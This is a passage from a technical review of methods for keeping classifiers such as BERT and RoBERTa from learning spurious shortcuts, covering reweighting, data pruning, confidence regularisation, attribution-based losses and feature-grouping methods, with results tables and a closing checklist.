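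Swayamdipta and colleagues sorted examples by the main model's behaviour. After each epoch they recorded the probability that RoBERTa-large gave to the true label. The average over epochs is the model's confidence in an example, and the standard deviation is the example's variability. They then trained new models on different thirds of the data. The MNLI challenge set contains pairs that test particular kinds of reasoning, and the WinoGrande challenge set is an older set of similar puzzles.

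| Training data | MNLI | MNLI challenge set | WinoGrande | WinoGrande challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.2% | 65.0% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 89.8% | 64.6% | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | not reported | not reported | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Third with the lowest confidence | 89.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Third with the highest variability | 90.1% | 66.9% | 78.7% | 87.6% |

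RoBERTa learned less from the examples it found easiest than from random ones, which supports giving easy examples less weight but not removing them all. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the most variable examples, using less than a quarter of WinoGrande, training failed and the model did no better than always giving the most common answer. Replacing a few of these examples with easy ones made training work again, though accuracy on the challenge set then fell somewhat.

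These results give little evidence of whether a biased model flags the right examples, since an example can be easy for RoBERTa because of a shortcut or because the relation between the sentences is plain. But RoBERTa-large lost only 0.4 points on MNLI when trained without two thirds of the pairs, so a smaller effective sample probably explains little of the 2.2 points that BERT lost under reweighting. Most of that loss would then come from lost evidence or from losing accuracy that depended on the shortcut.

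A less biased selection doesn't guarantee a robust model either. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested methods for choosing small training subsets on ten datasets with known shortcuts. They measure bias by dividing a shortcut's frequency within one class by its frequency in the whole dataset, and take the largest such ratio. In Waterbirds, water appears behind 95% of waterbirds but 26% of all birds, a ratio of about 3.7. Some methods lowered this ratio by preferring difficult examples, but the resulting models were not reliably more robust.

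### Which examples teach the shortcut

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) planted a shortcut in images they chose from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network on the unaltered images and used each image's error early in training to measure how hard its real features are to learn. They then drew a vertical line through 100 images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. To test whether the new network relied on the line, they added the line to test images of a second class and counted how many the network assigned to the first.

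The network made almost no such mistakes when the line was in the 100 easiest images, but it misclassified nearly all the test images when the line was in the 100 hardest. In the easy case, the network relied on the line early in training but later stopped.

A version of the experiment on MNLI uses the word "never". Mulchandani and Kim removed every pair with a negation word, which left 191,504, and added "never" to the end of 100 contradictions. They also added it to test pairs with the other two labels:

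| Contradictions with an added "never" in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
| The 100 easiest | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest | 1.04% |

They conclude that examples with easy real features do not contribute to the shortcut. The 12-point fall on MNLI suggests that these examples contribute something, but examples with hard real features clearly contribute far more. The shortcut also predicted the label perfectly in this training data, whereas in the original MNLI only 76% of the pairs with a negation are contradictions.

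The size of the training error explains the difference. A pair that the main model can already solve produces little error, so it does little to strengthen a shortcut. On a hard pair the error is large, and relying on "never" is the easiest way to reduce it. Some of the hardest pairs may also have wrong labels, since Swayamdipta and colleagues found many labelling errors among the examples their model struggled to learn. In such a pair, "never" may be the only evidence for the label.

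A biased model that relies on the word "never" correctly predicts both the easy and the hard contradictions containing it, so it flags them all, even though most of the harm comes from down-weighting the hard ones.

Mulchandani and Kim tested this by removing examples from a set of celebrity photographs used to train a network to recognise gender. In the training data, only men wore glasses. Removing the 10% of men with glasses whose real features were hardest to learn made the network much more accurate on women with glasses. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, brought no improvement. This is strong evidence that which examples are removed matters more than how many. Overall accuracy did not fall much when the hard examples were removed.

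When the shortcut is weak, as it is in these photographs, images with the shortcut occur at every level of difficulty, so it is enough to remove a small share of the hardest images in each class, without knowing which of them contain the shortcut. When the shortcut is strong, it makes even examples with difficult real features easy to learn, so the hardest examples are mostly bias-conflicting. Removing those would strengthen the correlation between the shortcut and the label. For Waterbirds and MNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used the true group labels and removed hard examples only from groups with the shortcut.

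Their method worked when they removed anywhere from 25% to 75% on Waterbirds and from 20% to 33% on MNLI. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so nearly all of the loss on Waterbirds must be on bias-aligned images, where the background had helped. On Waterbirds they also made the two classes equal in size, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

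Whole subpopulations can be harmful too. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* describes a test of recognising age in celebrity photographs. The researchers used extra annotations to divide the training images into subpopulations, then removed the five with the most harmful average effect on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%.

### Training on a tenth of the data

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) try to separate the difficulty of the shortcut from that of the real features without group labels. They train a biased network that gives more and more weight to the examples it finds easy. They then train a second network, adding the logarithm of the biased network's probabilities to its output, as in a product of experts. Each example gets two scores, its average loss over training in each network.

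A high loss in the biased network suggests that an example has no strong shortcut, and the method selects from these examples first. It fills the remaining places with examples that have the shortcut. If the subset is large, it selects those whose real features are easiest to learn, in line with Mulchandani and Kim's results. If the subset is small, it selects from the whole range of difficulty to keep the examples varied.

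They then trained an ordinary classifier on a tenth of each dataset. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars, background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2% | 56.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Random tenth, groups balanced with true labels | 92.7% | 71.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
| Tenth chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

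The comparison with a random tenth shows that the gains come from how the examples were selected. A random tenth of Waterbirds contains only about six waterbirds on land, which explains the low worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy on that subset was still 96.7%, so anyone checking only the average would have missed the problem.

The third row is a harder test, because it balances the groups but picks the examples within them at random. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this random selection did about as well as the two scores, so the balance of the groups could explain the whole gain there. On MetaShift, a set of photographs in which the background is the shortcut, the two scores did 9 points better, which suggests that the choice of examples within groups matters too. The scores also did better on the coloured digits, but the results for balanced groups varied widely between runs.

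Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and from 87.3% to 85.0% on MetaShift, but rose from 83.3% to 86.9% on UrbanCars and from 76.0% to 91.8% on the digits. So discarding nine tenths of the data can improve even average accuracy if the method keeps the right examples, including some that contain the shortcut.

### When debiasing is worse than doing nothing

*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss of accuracy on the full version of UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object are shortcuts. Without debiasing, a linear classifier trained on the features of a fixed, large pretrained image model got 81.2% of the test images right overall and 38.7% in the worst group where both shortcuts mislead. Four methods that first edit the features to remove shortcuts lowered the worst-group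 figure to between 3.2% and 11.3%.

Some of these methods use a language model to guess the shortcuts. When Mertia and colleagues gave two of these methods the true shortcuts instead, worst-group accuracy rose to 17.7% and 21.0%, still well below the result without debiasing. The researchers suggest that the features for the two shortcuts overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other behind, and that the editing also removes information about the cars.

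Overall accuracy also fell, to between 50.8% and 73.8% for the four methods, so the classifier had not simply traded accuracy gained from shortcuts for robustness. The result also depends on how the final classifier works. When Mertia and colleagues assigned each image to the class whose text description it matched best, two of the editing methods reached 58.1% and 61.3% in the worst group, more than the linear classifier reached without debiasing.

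None of the methods in this comparison flags examples or changes their weights, so the results are not evidence that flagging fails. They do suggest that it is risky to remove information that a shortcut shares with the real task. A biased model that is given too much of the input can also cause this information to be removed. On UrbanCars, the reweighting in *Echoes* worked better, raising worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy.

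## Rules that look beyond correctness

In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues built a debiasing method that checks during training whether the main model and the biased model rely on the same words, and down-weights a flagged example only if they do. This per-example check replaces the third link of the chain, the assumption that the main model will use the biased model's shortcut.

### Comparing attributions during training

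Removing one token at a time takes a separate run of the model for every token, which would be slow at every training step. The 2023 method uses gradient times input instead, which needs one backward pass. BERT represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient shows how much a logit would change if one of these numbers changed slightly, and multiplying it by the number itself estimates the effect of shrinking that number to zero. The attribution of token *j* is the length of the resulting list:

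attribution of token *j* = ‖ (∂z / ∂hⱼ) ⊙ hⱼ ‖

where z is the logit of the model's prediction, hⱼ is the embedding and ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. The similarity *s* is again the cosine between the two models' attribution vectors.

Because lengths can't be negative, *s* lies between 0 and 1 and no longer distinguishes a word that supports a label from one that counts against it. Unrelated models can also have a fairly high *s*. If the two models' attributions were independent random numbers from an exponential distribution, *s* would be about 0.5 on a long input. The thresholds from the 2021 study therefore don't apply here, and the method has no thresholds of its own.

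Instead, *s* sets the mixture of two losses:

loss = s\* × (product-of-experts loss) + α (1 − s\*) × (ordinary cross-entropy)

s\* = *s*^(c(y)^β)

Here c(y) is the probability that the product of experts assigns to the true label, and α and β are positive numbers chosen in advance. When c(y) is close to 1, the exponent is also close to 1 and s\* is close to *s*. If the biased model gives a wrong label very high probability, c(y) is small and s\* moves towards 1, so the product loss dominates regardless of the attributions. With β = 1, the attributions therefore matter mainly for flagged examples.

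Suppose the biased model gives the true label of the "never" pair a probability of 0.9, the main model gives it 0.6, and both split the rest evenly. Then c(y) is 0.96, the product loss is 0.036 and ordinary cross-entropy is 0.511. With α = β = 1, the settings for MNLI, the result is:

| | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted similarity s\* | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Part from the product loss | 0.033 | 0.008 |
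| Part from cross-entropy | 0.049 | 0.403 |
| Total loss | 0.082 | 0.410 |
| Push on the true label's logit | 0.07 | 0.32 |

The push would be 0.40 in ordinary training and 0.04 in a plain product of experts. So the pair keeps most of its influence if the main model also uses "worked", but loses most of it if both models use only "never".

For FEVER, the settings were α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. With these settings, the same example at similarity 0.2 has a loss of 0.13 and a push of 0.10, a quarter of the ordinary push, so even an example that the two models handle very differently keeps only a small part of its weight.

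The last row of the table treats s\* as fixed. If training also adjusted the main model to change s\*, the model could reduce its loss on this pair from 0.41 to 0.08 by becoming more like the biased model.

### Whether the similarity can be trusted

The biased model for MNLI was TinyBERT, and for FEVER it was a BERT-base that received only the claims. Modarressi and colleagues stored each biased model's attributions once but recomputed the main model's during training, so an example's weight can change as the main model learns. This removes one objection to the 2021 study, which examined only finished models. But the weighting may work badly early in training. If the main model's attributions are still arbitrary, that alone could make the similarity low, and the example would get ordinary cross-entropy just when BERT learns shortcuts fastest.

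On FEVER the similarity also covers only the words of the claim, so it can't show whether the main model uses the evidence.

The choice of attribution method is less worrying than the poor results for gradient times input suggest. In the planted-shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, only 29% to 59% of its top-ranked tokens on BERT were the planted ones. That version adds up the products, so positive and negative ones can cancel out. A plain gradient did about as badly when they averaged its components, but reached 87% to 100% when they took its length. Cancellation is probably the main problem, and the 2023 method avoids it by taking a length, though the tests did not include its exact formula.

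Using attributions in training could also make them less informative, if the model learned to rely on a word in ways they don't detect. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested this in hate-speech classifiers trained to put less weight on words about race. Attributions from removing words, and most of those based on vector lengths, still revealed biased predictions, but those based on attention became much less reliable.

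### What six runs can show

The natural comparison is with a fixed mixture of the same two losses, which ignores attributions. The table gives the mean accuracy over six random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets. The last column estimates how much the difference would vary by chance if someone repeated the whole experiment:

standard error = √((SD₁² + SD₂²) / 6)

| Test set | With attributions | Fixed mixture | Difference | Standard error |
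|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 68.06 (0.66) | 66.56 (0.66) | +1.50 | 0.38 |
| MNLI | 82.81 (0.26) | 83.34 (0.33) | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 66.97 (2.00) | 65.18 (2.25) | +1.79 | 1.23 |
| FEVER | 85.48 (1.09) | 86.09 (0.72) | −0.61 | 0.53 |

With six runs per method, a difference has to be about 2.2 or 2.3 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test. The gain on HANS (3.9 standard errors) and the loss on MNLI (3.1) pass, but the two FEVER differences (1.5 and 1.1) do not. The gain on FEVER-Symmetric is the largest of the four in absolute terms and may be real, but a difference of that size would need about 12 runs per method to reach two standard errors. These calculations don't account for the tuning, which covered 24 combinations of α and β.

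The fixed mixture, which doesn't use attributions, accounted for most of the improvement over ordinary BERT: 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained on HANS and 8.7 of the 10.5 on FEVER-Symmetric.

If debiasing wastes flagged examples, restoring the weight of those that the main model handles differently should improve accuracy. The results fit this: a plain product of experts scored 81.10% on MNLI and 68.04% on HANS, and using attributions raised MNLI accuracy by 1.7 points while leaving HANS accuracy unchanged. But the fixed mixture raised MNLI accuracy by 2.2 points without checking how either model reached its answers. Evidently, giving some weight back to every flagged example recovers most of the accuracy that the product lost.

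Compared with the fixed mixture, the attributions raised accuracy on HANS and lowered it on MNLI. Stronger debiasing usually has this effect, whereas recovering wasted examples should have raised MNLI accuracy. There is some sign of a better trade-off, because the method got 68.06% on HANS with 82.81% on MNLI, and a straight line between the plain product and the fixed mixture gives about 66.9% on HANS at that MNLI accuracy. But a fixed mixture with slightly more of the product loss might also beat that line.

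A direct test would shuffle the similarities among examples with the same label and a similar probability from the biased model. Accuracy would fall if the attributions identify the right examples, and stay the same if they only set the average mixture. Without this control, the MNLI results are weak evidence that particular flagged examples were being wasted, and the FEVER results are even weaker evidence.

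### Softening the target

Confidence regularisation, which *Mind the Trade-off* introduced, keeps every example at full weight and changes what the main model should predict. It first trains an ordinary model, the teacher, on the same data. If t(k) is the teacher's probability for label *k* and b(y) is the biased model's probability for the true label, the main model's target is

target(k) = t(k)^(1 − b(y)) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1 − b(y))

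The main model then trains with ordinary cross-entropy against this target. If b(y) is 0, the target is the teacher's own prediction. As b(y) approaches 1, the target approaches equal probabilities for all labels. For example, if the teacher assigns a probability of 0.96 to contradiction and 0.02 to each of the other two labels, and b(y) is 0.9, the target is 0.42 for contradiction and 0.29 for each of the others.

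Keeping the full weight doesn't mean that the example teaches as much as before. For this target, and a biased model that splits its remaining probability evenly, the push on the true label is:

| Main model's probability for the true label | Ordinary training | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | up 0.90 | up 0.33 | up 0.32 |
| 0.33 | up 0.67 | up 0.10 | up 0.09 |
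| 0.90 | up 0.10 | up 0.01 | down 0.48 |

The two debiasing methods are almost identical here until the main model becomes confident. After that, confidence regularisation pulls the probability back down to 0.42. The true label is still the most probable one, so the main model can meet the target and answer correctly. A product of experts does not guarantee this if the biased model is overconfident.

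The results fit this account. The biased models used overlap features for HANS and PAWS, and the claim alone for FEVER. The figures are percentages, with standard deviations over five runs in brackets where they matter most:

| Training | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 61.1 (1.1) | 85.8 | 57.9 (1.1) | 96.9 | 9.8 |
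| Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 (2.6) | 83.3 | 61.7 (1.5) | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 (1.2) | 86.4 | 60.5 (0.4) | 91.0 | 19.8 |

Confidence regularisation matched the product of experts on HANS and lost no accuracy on MNLI. Both methods used the same biased model, so this is better evidence than the attribution results that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. The flagged examples contained something useful for ordinary accuracy, and a different loss function could keep it. But the experiment doesn't show whether the main model learned to compare sentences better or just kept giving answers that the shortcut also gives.

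Part of the gain does not come from flags. A main model trained on the teacher's unchanged predictions, with no biased model, reached 64.4% on HANS, which accounts for 3.3 points of the 8.0-point gain. Using the softened probability of the true label as an example weight, without the teacher's other probabilities, gave 65.3%.

The method replaces only the final inference, that an example should count for less because the main model will use the shortcut. It still relies on the biased model's output, so it also lowers confidence on pairs that the main model solves properly. This may matter little if only the predicted label is used, but it does matter if someone needs the probabilities.

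Confidence regularisation also fails when the biased model is confident about too much of the data. On the Quora pairs, the overlap model gave the true label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of the training examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. With two labels, if the teacher gives the true label a probability of 0.98 and the biased model gives it 0.9, the target is only 0.60. Much of the data therefore had nearly uniform targets, and accuracy on ordinary Quora duplicates fell from 88.4% to 85.0%. Adding 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data helped, because they supplied examples where overlap predicts the wrong label. Confidence regularisation then reached 77.05% on PAWS, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training on the same data.

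The choice of biased model matters here too. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) reimplemented the method with a biased BERT trained on a small sample. On FEVER-Symmetric, the method scored 56.2%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. On HANS pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 18.4%. On the pairs that merely share words, it rose from 38.9% to 53.2%, but the standard deviations over five runs were 18.8 and 14.2 points, so that gain is uncertain.

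### Masking the influential words

Another way to keep every example is to hide the suspected shortcut and train the model to give the same answer without it. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinarily trained BERT to find the three tokens with the highest attributions in each example. It then trains the main model with a penalty for any difference between its predictions with and without these tokens.

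This treats a large attribution as a sign of a shortcut, which is risky when the label depends on the word. If the method masks "never" in "never worked", the pair is no longer a contradiction, but the penalty still rewards the model for predicting the same label. The paper acknowledges this problem, using "excellent" in a film review as its example. It therefore masks at random, with a probability that depends on how strongly a small classifier favours one label given only the three tokens. On FEVER-Symmetric, always masking scored 55.1%, the same as ordinary BERT, and random masking scored 59.2%. On HANS, always masking raised accuracy from 62.4% to 67.4%, and random masking raised it to 68.6%. Random masking left MNLI accuracy unchanged at 84.5%. The paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the smaller differences are hard to judge.

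The small classifier's predictions are doubtful evidence of bias. It got 97.25% of MNLI examples right from three tokens each, whereas a BERT trained on whole hypotheses gets about half right. The small classifier was tested on examples from the training data of the BERT that chose and encoded the tokens, and the tokens were chosen using the true label. Much of the accuracy probably comes from label information leaking through these steps. If so, the classifier could be confident about almost any example, whether or not the example contains a shortcut.

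### Grouping examples by the main model's features

Both the attribution loss and confidence regularisation still need a biased model. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the features inside an ordinarily trained main model. Its method, NSF, represents each class by its centroid, the average of its examples' features. NSF treats an example as bias-conflicting if it is closer to another class's centroid than to its own class's centroid. For instance, a waterbird on land may be closer to the landbird centroid.

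The paper justifies this with a simple model of the data. Let the label *y* be 1 or −1, and let the features be

x = (B*a*, *y*, noise)

where *a* is the shortcut, also 1 or −1, and B is its strength relative to the real feature. The shortcut agrees with the label in a share ρ of the examples. The centroid of class *y* is then ((2ρ − 1)B*y*, *y*, 0), and an example is closer to the wrong centroid if its features, multiplied by its own centroid and summed, give a negative number. For a bias-conflicting example, where *a* = −*y*, that number is

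1 − (2ρ − 1)B²

So the rule separates the groups perfectly if (2ρ − 1)B² is greater than 1. B must exceed 1.05 when the shortcut holds for 95% of the examples, 1.41 at 75%, and 2.24 at 60%. If B is below the threshold, no example crosses over and the method finds nothing. The paper names weak biases as its main limitation. Real features are noisier than in this model, so some examples will cross over because they are unusual or mislabelled.

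This grouping is still close to sorting by correctness, because an example is closer to the wrong centroid exactly when a nearest-centroid classifier would misclassify it. In effect, NSF builds a biased model from the main model's own features and sorts examples by that model's mistakes. This replaces the first steps of the inference with ones that depend on the model that needs correcting, but a mistake can still have causes other than a shortcut.

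NSF's next steps add more evidence. It averages the two groups' means within each class, weighting them equally, and learns to rescale the features so that every example moves towards this neutral mean, which shrinks features that differ between the groups. It then retrains only the final classifier, drawing equally from examples that were nearest their own class's centroid from the start and examples that began nearer the wrong centroid but returned to their own class after the rescaling.

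Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 68.1% to 73.1% on MNLI, while average accuracy fell by 1.7 points on each. The paper also includes the kind of control that the attribution method lacks. When random groups replaced the ones used to learn the rescaling, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 74.0%, so the grouping matters there.

Automatic clustering, another way of grouping features, almost never produced usable group labels in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), possibly because the groups differ so much in size. The researchers had to sort the clusters by hand.

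### Proposing a shortcut and testing it separately

The main model's features may not show the shortcut clearly. CHORD, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, describe, therefore takes proposals from other models and tests each one on the main model:

1. Several pretrained models, such as the image models CLIP and DINO, each divide every class in two with the nearest-centroid rule. The main model's own features supply another division.
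2. For each division, the method rescales the main model's features to shrink the difference between the two parts.
3. It keeps an example if the main model's features originally placed it nearer the wrong class and the rescaling brings it back to its own. The paper calls this a reversal.
4. It gives more weight to examples with more support across the models, and retrains the final classifier on equal numbers of kept examples and examples that were nearest their own class from the start.

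The other models take no part in the final predictions. Worst-group accuracy improved on all five benchmarks that the two papers share, including CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 68.1% | 57.1% | 31.2% |
| NSF | 91.1% | 84.3% | 73.1% | 79.5% | 70.2% |
| CHORD | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 71.4% |

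The figures for CHORD average ten runs of the final classifier on one fixed set of features, so they leave out the variation from training the main model. On CelebA, the researchers also trained three main models from different seeds. CHORD averaged 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the version without other models averaged 82.9%, so the gain of 5.7 points is much larger than the variation between seeds.

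The test in step 3 checks the third link of the chain, whether the main model uses the proposed shortcut. Controls on CelebA suggest that it partly filters out bad proposals. With proposals from CLIP alone, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with or without the test. With a random division, it was 83.4% with the test and 77.1% without it. The test therefore prevents much of the damage from a bad proposal, but some examples evidently pass it even when the division is meaningless. When random divisions replaced all six pretrained models' proposals, accuracy fell from 89.1% to 75.3%, so the method needs mostly good proposals.

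A reversal is also weaker evidence than an edited input. It shows that an example moves back to its class when certain features shrink, but not that the classifier's answer would change if someone replaced the photograph's background. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) also tests the model's internal features without changing the image. It breaks the model's activations into concepts and measures which ones would grow or shrink in a small step towards a better prediction.

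NSF and CHORD both look for bias-conflicting examples and sample all the others without checking which flagged examples the main model solves properly. A waterbird on water gets the same weight whether the model recognises it by its beak or by the lake. This may do little harm, because the model has already learned its features from every example at full weight, and only the final classifier is trained on the new balance. The approach needs labelled examples for the correction, and the real features must be recoverable from the ordinary model. CHORD also needs suitable pretrained models, which may not exist in specialised fields.

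### Deciding whether to down-weight a flagged example

MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, too many to examine by hand. Researchers can instead examine a sample from each combination of label and suspected shortcut and apply the result to the rest of that group. With a sample of 200, the estimated share of the group that the main model answers using the shortcut is accurate to within about 7 percentage points.

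1. **Check the biased model's answer.** Use a biased model that never trained on the example, and compare its probability for the true label with what guessing would give. If the two are close, keep the full weight.
2. **Find the shortcut.** Look for a feature in the example that points to the true label and that the biased model could have used. If there is none, the example may simply be easy, so keep the full weight.
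3. **Decide whether the label depends on that feature.** A background can change without changing the bird. Removing "never" can change the label.
4. **Edit the input and run the main model.** If the label doesn't depend on the feature, change the feature and see whether the prediction stays the same. If it does, keep the feature and change the rest so that the label changes. Make a harmless edit of similar length for comparison. If the main model answers correctly, keep the full weight. Attribution similarity can help to choose which examples to edit first.
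5. **Check how hard the example is without the shortcut.** If the main model follows the shortcut, start with the examples whose real features are hard to learn, since these teach the shortcut most strongly.
6. **Lower the weight only as far as the balance requires.** Stop when the shortcut no longer predicts the label across the dataset. Going further teaches the opposite shortcut.
7. **Compare with shuffled weights.** Train at least six times with the chosen weights and six times with the same weights shuffled within each combination of label and shortcut. If the difference is within seed noise, use one weight for the whole group.
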